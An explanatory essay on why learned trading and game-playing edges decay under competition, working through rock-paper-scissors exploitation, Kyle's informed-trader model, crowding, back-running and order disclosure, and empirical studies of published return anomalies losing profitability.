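# Why learned edges decay when competitors can observe and exploit them

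## What a learned edge is and how it can be lost

An edge is an expected profit above what a competitor without the same knowledge would earn. A card player who has spotted an opponent's nervous habit has an edge, and so does a fund whose model predicts which shares will rise next month (investors call this edge "alpha"). People have always found edges by watching and guessing, and programs now find them by trying actions, recording what each one earned and repeating the profitable ones. Such a program usually learns a regularity in how other people or programs behave, and they can change their behaviour. Edge decay occurs when a real edge shrinks over time because other agents change what they do.

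In most prediction problems, predicting something well does not change it. *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, by the investment firm AQR, gives the example of image recognition, where cats do not start turning into dogs once an algorithm can recognize them. But share prices shift when traders get good at predicting them, because share trading is an adversarial market, a setting in which other agents gain by taking, copying or blocking one's profit. Similarly, an auction bidder who works out that badly photographed lots sell cheap will soon face competition for them, because other bidders want the same bargains.

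### A biased opponent

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work through completely. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

A learning program that knows nothing about this opponent tries all three moves and keeps score. The score is its reward signal, the number it receives after each action and that learning is meant to increase. For a trading program, the reward might be the day's profit. Learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A policy can respond to events ("play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move"), and it can choose moves at random. The policy worth learning here is to always play paper.

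Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected earnings per round are the opponent's share of rock minus the opponent's share of scissors, or 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against the others' fixed strategies. A player who knew nothing and chose at random would earn 0 on average, so the whole 0.25 is edge.

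The arrangement is not stable, because the opponent is losing a quarter-point a round and would do better to change. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) proves that this still holds over many matches when players can look up each other's records. A player using this strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, including the biased one, whom a player could beat by exploiting the bias. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same limitation in poker, where equilibrium play is safe but can win less than an exploiting strategy would against weak opponents.

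Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win from a policy beyond the value of the game, which is what a player earns when both sides play the equilibrium (here, 0). The biased opponent has an exploitability of 0.25, and playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper takes full advantage of the biased opponent, but its exploitability is 1, the worst possible, because an opponent who plays only scissors wins every round. That makes it four times as exploitable as the biased opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) pairs exploitability with "gain", a strategy's earnings above the value of the game against one particular opponent. Always playing paper has a gain of 0.25 against the biased opponent, and a designer can give up some of that gain to reduce exploitability.

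### Correction, counter-exploitation and crowding

Suppose the opponent notices that she is losing and starts to play less rock. At 40 per cent rock and 30 per cent each of the others, paper earns 0.10 a round. At equal thirds it earns nothing, though the learner keeps what it has already won. This is correction, in which the exploited side removes its own mistake. To do this, she needs to know about her habit but not who was profiting from it.

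She might instead notice that the learner always throws paper, and switch to scissors. The learner then loses 1 a round, and 250 rounds wipe out the expected winnings of the previous 1,000. This is counter-exploitation, in which an opponent learns a strategy that profits from the learner's predictable behaviour. It requires more of her than correction does, because she has to predict the learner's next move. It also makes her exploitable, because a player who always throws scissors loses every round to rock.

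In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had students play 300 rounds each against one of eight programs, and analysed the games of 192 students. Each program kept a tally of one kind of habit in the student's play and chose the move that would beat the student's most likely next move. The programs were therefore learning to exploit the students.

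The two simplest programs kept only three counts, such as how often a student repeated a move or shifted to the one that beats it. Students won 17 of 21 games against one of these programs and 22 of 26 against the other. Random play would have only broken even on average, so Brockbank and Vul conclude that the students had found ways to counter-exploit. Three programs kept nine counts. Students roughly broke even with two of them, as correction would predict, and beat the third. The programs with 27 counts, which tracked habits such as what a student plays after a particular pair of earlier moves, won on average. Against the two strongest of these, only 4 of 20 students and 4 of 26 drew or won.

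How long an edge survives seems to depend largely on how hard the habit is for its owner to see. An average near zero can come from a mix of winners and losers, so the evidence for correction is weaker than the evidence for counter-exploitation. The participants were also students in a single session, and a trading firm with months of records and a research staff might well work out a habit that the students could not. Still, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) notes that people in such games often try to outwit their opponents when, in theory, they should randomise.

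An edge can also go unused. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* draws on more than 2.6 million matches of a 2007 Facebook version of the game, in which the app showed each player the opponent's past throws before a match began. Many players reacted to what they saw, which made them predictable. By the study's estimate, someone who responded optimally to that predictability would have won about 14.3 cents per dollar staked on each throw, while the average experienced player won about 1.5 cents. The likely reason is that the app did not show players their own past throws, so they had to remember them to predict how an opponent would react.

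Crowding, the decay that comes from rivals acting on the same signal, needs a different example, because a two-player game has no rivals for the prize. Suppose a wholesaler misprices one crate every morning, at 100 below what it will resell for. One buyer has learned to spot the crate, and inspecting the stock costs her 20 a morning, so she makes 80. Then other buyers learn to spot it too. If *n* buyers each pay 20 to inspect and are equally likely to reach the crate first, each expects to make 100/*n* − 20. That is 30 each for two buyers, 5 for four, and nothing for five. A sixth would put them all at an expected loss. The profit disappears because too many buyers compete for the same crate, even though the wholesaler has not corrected his price and nobody is exploiting the buyers.

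In a share market, the available profit shrinks as traders pursue it, because buying moves the price. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, describe traders who predict a rise and keep buying until the price reaches the level their information predicted. AQR, where all three work, describes such trading as "correcting" prices, but it is also crowding, because rival buyers close the gap even if the people who sold too cheaply learn nothing. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) uses "signal crowding" for a version in which AI trading programs converge on the same signals because they share training data and designs.

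### Losses that only look like decay

Sometimes an edge seems to decay when it never existed. If a learner watches 20 rounds of an opponent who plays three moves at random with equal probability, there is more than a one-in-four chance that one move will appear in at least ten of those rounds. The learner will mistake this for a bias and play the counter-move, which earns nothing on average. Its record will then look like an edge of 0.25 or more that faded. The same pattern can appear when a model remembers outcomes from its training data and is later tested on predicting them.

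A real edge can also disappear because conditions change. Suppose the biased opponent favoured rock because she was playing in thick winter gloves. In spring she takes them off and starts throwing rock, paper and scissors equally often. The learner's earnings drop from 0.25 to 0, as they would under full correction, but the opponent hasn't noticed the exploitation or reacted to it. Conditions change in markets too, and AQR mentions technological innovations that alter the structure of the economy.

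This case differs from decay because the profit would have disappeared even if nobody had acted on the regularity. That is true of the gloves, but the lone buyer of the crate would still be making her 80. The earnings record alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and the difference matters for what to do next. A learner that hides its play better may slow down correction and counter-exploitation, but it cannot prevent a loss caused by the arrival of spring.

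### What a measured reward describes

The learner's +0.25 is the opponent's share of rock minus her share of scissors, and she controls both. A reward measured against fixed opponents depends on how those opponents played at the time, so it is not a lasting property of the policy.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests a policy against 43 programs, most of them from two competitions of the early 2000s, in matches of 1,000 rounds. One program plays 20 per cent rock, 20 per cent paper and 60 per cent scissors whatever its opponent does. Always playing rock should win about 400 points a match against it (1,000 × (0.60 − 0.20)). Across the whole set, however, always playing rock loses about 610 points a match on average, and in its worst matchup it loses all 1,000 rounds.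 The set includes a program that plays to beat its opponent's most frequent move, so a constant policy does not keep its advantage for long.

More capable learners show a milder version of the problem. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural-network agent against the full set of programs, and it scored about 220 points a match. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it scored 120 to 130. The score fell because the opponents were different, not because anyone had studied the agent and prepared a reply. The agent still kept more than half of its score, which suggests that the programs share some patterns of play and that part of what it learned was general. But another part applied only to the programs it had trained on.

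A backtest, which is a trial of a strategy on recorded data, has this limitation because the recorded agents cannot react. Playing always-paper against 1,000 recorded rounds of the biased opponent yields a profit of around 250, and repeating the replay a hundred times yields the same profit each time, since the recorded opponent never switches to scissors. A backtest can estimate gain against the opponents it contains, but not exploitability, which depends on moves that those opponents never made.

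*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' flaws but remain exploitable themselves. To address this, it calculates how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, then averages the gains. When the learner always plays paper against the biased opponent, it could gain nothing by switching, but the opponent could gain 1.25 by improving its score from −0.25 to +1. The average gain is therefore 0.625, compared with 0 at equilibrium. The learner's score of +0.25 does not reveal this vulnerability.

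### Strategies that spread and fade

The best-known general account of how market edges come and go is the adaptive markets hypothesis. Lo (2004) proposed it in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* to reconcile the view that prices rationally and immediately reflect all information, which would leave no edges to find, with the view that fear and greed drive markets, which would leave plenty. In Lo's account, investors in a changing environment use simple rules that are good enough, competition weeds out the rules that stop being profitable, and the surviving investors adapt. A market's efficiency therefore varies with the number of competitors, the size of the available profits and the speed at which people learn, and a strategy that has faded may recover when conditions change. For example, risk arbitrage, which is usually a bet that announced takeovers will go through, did poorly for some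 time after deal-making slumped in 2001 and became popular again when mergers picked up. That episode is more like the winter gloves example than crowding, and the hypothesis covers both kinds of loss without distinguishing between them. Lo calls the framework qualitative, and it gives a reason to expect an edge to fade under competition but no estimate of how fast.

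## How competitors find an edge and trade it away

Calculating the loss requires a model of how prices respond to orders. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) studied how quickly private information gets into prices and how much it is worth to the only person who has it. Kyle calls that person an insider, but the same mathematics applies to a fund whose program has learned to predict a price, provided the prediction is right and nobody else has it.

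### One informed trader

A share will be worth *v* tomorrow. Given what is publicly known today, *v* is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. An informed trader knows *v* exactly and orders *x* shares, where negative *x* means selling. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to *v*, such as needing cash, and their combined order *u* is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. A market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and fills it at a price equal to the best estimate of *v* given that total. Competition among market makers makes them break even on average.

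Jiang (2025), in *Module 1* of a lecture course at Duke University, points out that without noise traders there would be no trade at all. Every order would come from someone who knew more than the market maker, so the market maker would expect to lose on each one and would refuse to deal.

The market maker raises the price in proportion to the total order:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The number λ is the price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price against the trader. The informed trader cannot see the noise orders when she places her own, so she expects to pay p₀ + λx and to earn

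(v − p₀ − λx) · x

This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). At that size, her buying has moved the price halfway from p₀ to *v*. If she bought more, she would earn a thinner margin on every share, including those she was going to buy anyway.

The market maker knows that such a trader exists and how she behaves, and must choose λ so that the price is right on average. The price should respond more to the total order when more of it comes from her. Jiang solves the two conditions together and gets λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

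Suppose p₀ is 100, σ_v is 10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is 0.005, so an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 5. If the share is really worth 110, the trader buys 1,000 and expects to pay 105, for a profit of 5,000. Her average profit over all possible values of *v*, σ_v·σ_u/2, is also 5,000 and comes entirely from the noise traders.

The price now reflects half of what she knew, even though the market maker never saw her order separately and learned nothing about her method. Using an edge therefore gives some of it away. Her profit depends on how well she can hide her trading. Kyle shows that if noise trading doubles, she doubles her order and her profit, and the price reveals exactly as much as before.

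### Rivals who know the same thing

Now suppose *N* traders have all learned to predict *v*. Each orders β(v − p₀) shares, where β measures how hard they trade on what they know. From any one trader's point of view, the other N − 1 will push the price up by λ(N − 1)β(v − p₀), and she does best by closing half of the gap that remains. Since all of them reason in the same way, her β must equal theirs, which gives

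β = 1/((N + 1)λ)

Together they close N/(N + 1) of the gap. One trader closes half, and four close four-fifths.

The market maker's λ is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of *v* from the total order, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total:

λ = Nβσ_v² / (N²β²σ_v² + σ_u²)

Putting the first equation into the second gives β = σ_u/(σ_v√N). Each trader's average profit is her order multiplied by the part of the gap that is still open, or βσ_v²/(N + 1). That comes to σ_v·σ_u/(√N(N + 1)) for each trader, and for all of them together

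total profit = σ_v·σ_u·√N/(N + 1)

The profits in the table are in units of σ_v·σ_u, so in the example 0.10 means 1,000.

| Informed traders | Expected price if the share is worth 110 | Total profit | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 108 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 109 | 0.30 | 0.033 |

Going from one trader to four cuts total profit by a fifth, but the first trader's profit by four-fifths. With nine traders, total profit is 40 per cent lower than with one, and each trader earns 93 per cent less than the first did alone. This crowding is harsher than in the example of the wholesaler's crate, where the buyers divided a prize of fixed size. It also makes a fund's own returns a poor guide to how much profit the pattern still yields. A fund that has lost 80 per cent of its edge might conclude that the pattern has nearly gone, when informed traders as a group are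 still making 80 per cent of what the fund once made alone.

The total falls because each trader ignores the cost she imposes on the others. If the four acted together, they would buy 1,000 shares in total and make 1,250 each. Acting separately, they buy 2,000 in total and make 1,000 each, because the buyer of each extra share keeps all the profit on it while all four pay the higher price.

Banerjee and Malikov (2025), in *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty*, find an exception when they drop the assumption that informed traders know how much noise trading to expect. The market maker still knows, and sets a steep price impact when there is little noise trading to hide informed orders. Colluding traders respond to that risk by cutting their orders sharply, and can cut them so far that they earn less than competing traders would.

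Suppose the variance of the noise orders is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 times its average, and the traders know *v* exactly. The equations then give two colluding traders a combined profit of 0.33 and two competing traders 0.38, or 0.19 each. The competing pair earns more only when the uncertainty about the variance is large. Below a threshold, the colluding pair earns more, as usual. A program that has only just learned to trade may well be unsure of the noise around it, so the result in the table may not always hold.

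### How rivals speed things up

When a trader's edge lasts for several rounds of trading, whatever she reveals today reduces what she can earn tomorrow. In Kyle's version with many rounds, a lone trader therefore holds back. As the rounds become more frequent, her information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected only at the end of trading. With the same amount of noise trading spread over the day, she earns exactly twice what she would in a single round, or 10,000 in the example.

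When several traders have the same private information, none of them gains by waiting to use it, because the others would take the profit. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modeled traders who share long-lived information and found that they reveal most of it very rapidly. As the time between trading rounds approaches zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

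Two rounds of trading are enough to see this. Fresh noise orders arrive in each round, with the same standard deviation σ_u. In the solution for a lone trader, the first price removes about 31 per cent of the market's uncertainty about *v*, measured as variance. She earns about 0.46 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, again in units of σ_v·σ_u. With four rivals, the first price removes about 77 per cent of the uncertainty. Their combined profit is 0.42 in the first round but only 0.19 in the second. So the first sign of competition may be that an edge stops lasting, while combined early profits look much the same as before.

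This depends on the rivals knowing the same thing. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes work by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader has a different, imperfect signal. Prices then reveal less, and traders may play a waiting game, because a trader who moves early teaches her rivals more than she teaches the market maker. Two funds that reached similar forecasts from unrelated data would therefore lose their edge more slowly than two that bought the same data. This is one reason *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* treats similarity among AI systems as a source of crowding.

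### What others can observe

So far, the rivals already have the information. Often they get it by watching someone else use it, which they can do in several ways.

Competitors can find a trader's edge through order flow, the stream of buy and sell orders that reaches a market. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission on firms that use pattern-recognition software to detect a large buyer from public data, or that "ping" trading venues with orders to find one. They also cite evidence from Di Maggio and colleagues that brokers sometimes leak informed clients' orders to their best customers.

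Mandatory disclosure is another way competitors find an edge. US company managers and large shareholders must report their trades in the company's shares, and big investment managers must list many of their holdings every quarter. A research paper that describes a profitable signal reveals more, because it gives readers the rule itself, although a later fall in returns does not prove that those readers caused it. On many blockchains, trades wait in a public queue before they happen, and a rival's program can copy one and pay a higher fee to go first, so the discoverer may earn nothing even the first time.

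Disclosing a trade harms a trader less than publishing a trading rule, which exposes every future trade that follows it. A disclosed trade exposes only one piece of information, and the trader may have another next month. The theory also has an exact solution for the case of disclosed trades.

### Adding noise to a disclosed order

*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) requires Kyle's trader to disclose each order after the market maker has filled it but before the next round. With two rounds, her old strategy no longer works, because if her first order were a fixed multiple of *v* − *p*₀, anyone could divide by that multiple and work out *v*.

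Making her money in the first round and then stopping is not an equilibrium either. A market maker who believed that the first order had revealed everything would fix the second price at the inferred value, regardless of later orders. She could then place a misleading first order, wait for the market maker to settle on the wrong price, and trade as much as she liked at that price. Vives notes that her potential profit would be unlimited.

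She solves this by adding a random number of shares to her first order. In equilibrium this noise has variance σ_u²/2, and so does the part of her order that reflects what she knows. The whole order then has variance σ_u², the same as the noise traders' order. This hides her among the noise traders until her order is disclosed, and even then the market cannot tell how much of it reflected what she knew.

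The price impact λ is now σ_v/(2√2·σ_u) in both rounds, or about 3.54 per 1,000 shares in the example. Once the market maker sees her first order x₁ free of the noise traders' orders, each share in it is twice as informative, and the estimate of *v* moves to p₀ + 2λx₁. In the second and last round she has nothing left to protect, so she trades as she would in a single round and expects to earn the square of the remaining gap divided by 4λ. Her total is

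(v − p₀ − λx₁)·x₁ + (v − p₀ − 2λx₁)²/(4λ)

When the second term is multiplied out, everything containing x₁ cancels, leaving (v − p₀)²/(4λ), so her expected profit is the same whatever she orders first. If the share is worth 110 and she buys nothing in the first round, she earns nothing then and about 7,071 in the second. If she buys 1,000 shares in the first round, she earns about 6,464 then and 607 in the second, for the same total. She is willing to randomise because doing so doesn't lower her expected profit. A rock-paper-scissors player is equally free to randomise against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, since every move earns zero on average.

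On average she makes about 0.71 σ_v·σ_u over the two rounds, compared with 0.88 when nobody sees her orders, so disclosure cuts her profit by roughly a fifth. Uncertainty about *v* also falls faster. Half of it is gone after the first disclosure, compared with 31 per cent after the first price when she trades in secret.

Without disclosure, the informed trader has no reason to add noise to her orders. Vives explains that Kyle's market maker responds to the total order by a fixed rule, so a random addition would only move her away from the best order size. With disclosure, adding noise helps her because the market maker will draw conclusions from her orders. The result is also more favourable to her than many real cases would be, because no rivals trade on the disclosure.

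### When rivals see only part of the order

Yang and Zhu model those rivals as "back-runners", who know nothing about the share's value and have no reason of their own to trade. After the first of two trading rounds, each back-runner receives a noisy signal of how much the informed investors bought or sold. In the second round, the back-runners trade alongside those investors and compete for the remaining profit.

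The investors randomise their first orders, as in the disclosure model, only if the back-runners' signals are accurate enough. Otherwise they trade without adding noise and accept some copying. A leak is more expensive when there are more back-runners, so the investors start randomising at a lower level of signal accuracy. With ten back-runners, they randomise even when the error in each signal is about as large as all the noise trading in the market.

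When investors are randomising and there are many back-runners, a more accurate signal can lower the back-runners' profits and raise the investors'. This is probably because more accurate signals make the back-runners more alike, so that they crowd one another, and give the investors more reason to obscure their orders. Crowding also hurts back-runners when the investors are not randomising. In that case, the back-runners' combined profit rises until there are three of them and falls after that, so Yang and Zhu infer that the business will tend towards three or four firms.

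Yang and Zhu cite some evidence of this from a study of Swedish shares by van Kervel and Menkveld (2019). The study followed high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, while large institutions carried out their orders. Some of these firms sold to an institution that was buying, as a market maker would. But if the order went on long enough, they switched and bought alongside it. That pattern fits a program that needs time to detect a large order. It would also appear if the firms were trading on the same news as the institution, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

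A Canadian study by Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) provides stronger evidence. It found the same kind of trading, and also that institutions' costs fell after a rule change made it more expensive for fast traders to send messages to exchanges. But the change will have affected everything those firms did, not just back-running. Sağlam (2018) found that large orders cost institutions more to complete when traders split them into regular sizes at regular intervals, as one would expect if others were looking for patterns.

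Yang and Zhu estimate that back-runners in US shares make 0.05 to 0.3 per cent of the value of retail trading, or billions of dollars a year, while the institutions they watch make 0.7 to 0.8 per cent. Yang and Zhu caution that these figures come from fitting a two-round model to plausible inputs, and nobody has measured the profits directly. If the figures are roughly right, the institutions keep much more of their edge than the back-runners take.

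### Why the edge need not reach zero

In the table, total profit keeps falling as traders arrive, and with enough of them it would approach zero. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why it should stop falling before then. Finding information costs money. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could recover that cost, so nobody would pay it, and the information would never get into prices. To resolve this problem, known as the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, prices must stay wrong by enough that traders can recover what they spend on finding information.

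Kyle's model can be used to calculate how many traders can profitably learn *v* and how much of the gap between price and value they leave. Suppose learning *v* costs 500 in the running example. With six informed traders, each earns about 583, for a net profit of 83. A seventh would reduce everyone's earnings to about 472, below the cost, so entry stops at six. Those six close six-sevenths of any gap, leaving one-seventh. If the cost falls to 100, twenty traders can profitably enter, and they close about 95 per cent of the gap.

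An edge can survive indefinitely even when the profit left after research costs is close to zero. A fund that judges its signal by trading profit alone may believe the signal is exceptional when the profit only covers what the fund spent on data. When research gets cheaper, existing edges shrink even if nobody has copied anyone, because more people can afford to look for them.

A second reason is how traders are funded. Kyle's informed traders care only about expected profit and can always fund their positions. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) considered professionals who trade with other people's money. A fund might buy a share at 90, knowing it to be worth 100. Before the price recovers, uninformed selling pushes it down to 80. The expected gain has risen from 11 per cent to 25 per cent, but the fund's clients see only that it has lost money, and some of them withdraw. The fund has to sell at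 80, which pushes the price further below 100 just when buying would be most profitable. A manager who foresees this will take a smaller position, so the mispricing can last even though several professionals know about it.

Risk alone would not make a mispricing last. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, made the traders in Kyle's model risk-averse and found that they use up their information quickly, whether they are alone or competing. A risk-averse trader wants to take her profit before the price can move against her. In Shleifer and Vishny's account, the mispricing lasts because investors can withdraw their money before the trade pays off.

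### A race that did not shrink the prize

In all of these models, rivals reduce total profit because their orders move the price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied an edge that competition did not shrink. A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, known by its ticker SPY, both track the S&P 500 index of US shares. When the price of one moves, the other should follow immediately. At the scale of milliseconds it does not, so a fast trader can briefly buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

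Between 2005 and 2011, firms spent heavily on shortening that moment, including on a new cable between the two cities. The median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per opportunity hardly changed, at around 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, with no sign that competition was reducing it. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

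A firm lost its edge completely unless it kept paying for more speed. A trader with the best equipment of 2005 would have been far too slow for the typical opportunity of 2011. But the profit available to the fastest trader did not shrink, so the edge would have appeared to decay in a study of a single firm but not in a study of the whole market.

The reason is that exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the futures jump, leaving a market maker's offer to sell SPY out of date. The market maker rushes to cancel it, and ten other firms rush to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the market maker loses the race ten times out of eleven. The winner buys at the old price, and the losers' orders don't affect that price. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the market maker sees all the orders together before setting a price, so each additional rival makes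 the trade more expensive for everyone.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing this rule with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at the single price that balances supply and demand. A one-millisecond lead over a rival then matters only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both firms' orders enter the same auction, and a firm can beat its rival only by offering a better price. If several firms know that SPY should be higher, they bid up the price, and most of the gain goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

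## Telling decay from an edge that was never real

In Kyle's model, the informed trader knows what the share is worth, so when her profit falls, other traders must be responsible. A fund that trades on a pattern it found in old prices cannot be so sure that other traders caused its profit to fall, because the pattern may have been an accident.

### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what a safe government bill pays) divided by its volatility, usually measured per year. Suppose a researcher uses ten years of data to test 100 strategies that have no edge, such as buying companies whose names begin with a vowel and selling the rest. Every true Sharpe ratio is 0, but the measured ones vary by luck. If a strategy's yearly return has standard deviation σ, its ten-year average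 has standard deviation σ/√10. Dividing by σ gives the standard deviation of the measured Sharpe ratios, 1/√10, or about 0.32.

To estimate how good the best of the 100 will look, let *z* be the level, in standard deviations above zero, that all 100 have an even chance of staying below. If Φ(z) is the probability that a single normally distributed result stays below *z*, then

Φ(z)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, so Φ(z) ≈ 0.993 and z ≈ 2.46

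The best strategy therefore has a median Sharpe ratio of 2.46 × 0.32, or about 0.78, and a mean of 0.79. Its expected Sharpe ratio afterwards is 0. Anyone who sees only that strategy's record will see what looks like an edge of nearly 0.8 that disappeared. The calculation assumes the strategies are independent. If many are variants of one idea, there are fewer separate chances to be lucky, and the best result will usually be lower.

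The winner would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance, because its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is about 2.5 and researchers usually require 2. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) cites a proposal by Harvey (2017) to require 3 instead. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 3 only about 13 per cent of the time, but the best of 1,000 would reach it about 74 per cent of the time. The right threshold therefore depends on how many strategies the researcher tried, which readers seldom know.

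Luck also makes real edges look better than they are. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios differ between strategies, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.32, the same as the spread due to luck. Then half of any measured Sharpe ratio is luck on average, and a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in a backtest should be expected to deliver 0.5. A real edge can therefore appear to lose half its value before any rival has noticed it.

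### What happened to 97 published strategies

Published research makes it possible to separate luck from competition because each strategy has two dates, the end of the data used to discover it and the publication of the paper. Any part of the edge that came from luck should disappear once that data ends, while most rivals will learn of the strategy only when the paper is published. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used these dates to study 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict US share returns.

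For each variable, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.) The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month during the original sample. They estimated that, compared with its own returns in that sample, a portfolio earned 0.150 percentage points a month less between the end of the sample and publication, a fall of 26 per cent, and 0.337 points less after publication, a fall of 58 per cent. They treat the 26 per cent as the most that luck and other flaws in the original research could explain. They attribute the remaining 32 points of the 58 per cent fall to investors trading on the published research.

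The subtraction assumes that luck caused all of the decline before publication and informed trading caused all of the further decline. McLean and Pontiff call the 32 points a lower bound on the effect of informed trading, because some investors may have read drafts and started trading early. Trading volume in the portfolios' shares rose before publication, which supports this. But the bound holds only if nothing else was reducing returns at the same time. Trading was becoming cheaper over the period, which would have helped investors exploit these patterns even without publication.

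They also ran a version that removes anything affecting all the portfolios in the same month. The declines are then 31 and 53 per cent, and the same subtraction leaves about 23 points. In a 2013 draft of the paper, which covered 82 variables, the declines were about 10 and 35 per cent, a difference of 25. The estimate of the total decline varies widely across these versions, but the part left for informed trading stays between 23 and 32 points.

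Other evidence in the study points to competition. After publication, portfolios of large, liquid shares earned less than portfolios of small or volatile shares, which are costly or risky for a rival to hold. Returns due to pure luck should not depend on how expensive the shares were to trade. The portfolios of small or volatile shares had also earned more before publication. The pattern therefore fits mispricing that traders were already competing to exploit, but it does not show that publication caused the difference.

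Short selling is more closely tied to publication. During the original sample periods, short sellers already bet slightly more against the shares each strategy would sell than against those it would buy. After publication, that gap roughly tripled.

The strongest evidence is a change in which portfolios moved together. Before publication, a portfolio's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished strategies and had no relation to those of published ones. After publication, its returns had almost no relation to those of unpublished strategies and a strong one to those of published strategies. McLean and Pontiff suggest that the same investors were now trading many published strategies, moving money into and out of them at the same time. It is hard to see how luck in the original data could produce that change.

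The timing also counts against luck as the only explanation. Returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, but average returns held up for the next twelve months. They then fell by more than 0.2 points a month, stayed near that lower level until two years after publication, and were about 0.4 points below the original level in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff warn that the estimates for individual years are imprecise. They can reject both the idea that returns did not fall after publication and the idea that they disappeared. Some returns should survive if research and trading are costly.

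### Which strategies lost the most

Falck and colleagues give luck a larger role. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and dropped 12 whose Sharpe ratio was below 0.3 even in the original period. The results on decay come from the remaining 60, or slightly fewer where a measure was missing. The median strategy kept 55 per cent of its original Sharpe ratio after publication.

They then examined what distinguished the strategies that lost most. They used four measures of how easily rivals could trade the same strategy, such as the size of the companies involved and how long the strategy held its shares. They used other measures to check for overfitting, which is fitting a strategy to accidents of one dataset. These included the number of calculations needed to produce the signal and how much the result depended on a few extreme returns.

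The year of publication alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in how much the strategies lost. For each year later that a strategy was published, it lost about five percentage points more of its original Sharpe ratio. The overfitting measures explained another 15 per cent, and the measures of how easily rivals could trade added almost nothing. Strategies that traded larger companies lost more, as crowding predicts, but this effect overlapped with the other explanations.

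The largest of these effects could reflect either overfitting or competition. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that later papers may contain more overfitted strategies, because researchers had already used up the easy ideas, but that the rise of hedge funds may also have brought rivals in faster. They also found that profits began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, which they suggest may be too fast for an inflow of rival money. Rivals who read early drafts could account for some of this early decline.

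Competition can also cause a large average loss without explaining why some strategies lost more than others. If rivals took 30 points from every strategy, measures of how easily they could trade would explain none of the differences between strategies. Among the overfitting measures, whether a strategy's original t-statistic was below 3, the most direct sign of a lucky result, explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. The study gives good reason to distrust complicated strategies that depend on a few extreme returns, but less reason to think that competition had little effect on the average strategy.

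### The same patterns in other countries

Researchers discovered most of these patterns in US data, so testing them in foreign markets helps show whether they were luck. A pattern that appeared in US share prices by chance should earn nothing in Germany or Korea. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 patterns in 39 markets. In the major foreign markets, after the original US sample period had ended, the patterns were still about two-thirds as profitable as they had originally been in the US, which is far more than luck would explain.

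Of the 39 countries, only the US had a reliable decline after publication, of 62 per cent in the main estimate. Jacobs and Müller infer that barriers to investing across borders kept rivals away from foreign markets, and that the US decline was mainly due to competition rather than luck. The missing foreign decline is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because researchers selected the patterns for their US returns. Luck would have inflated only those returns, so they would later fall without any matching decline abroad, even if competition had no effect.

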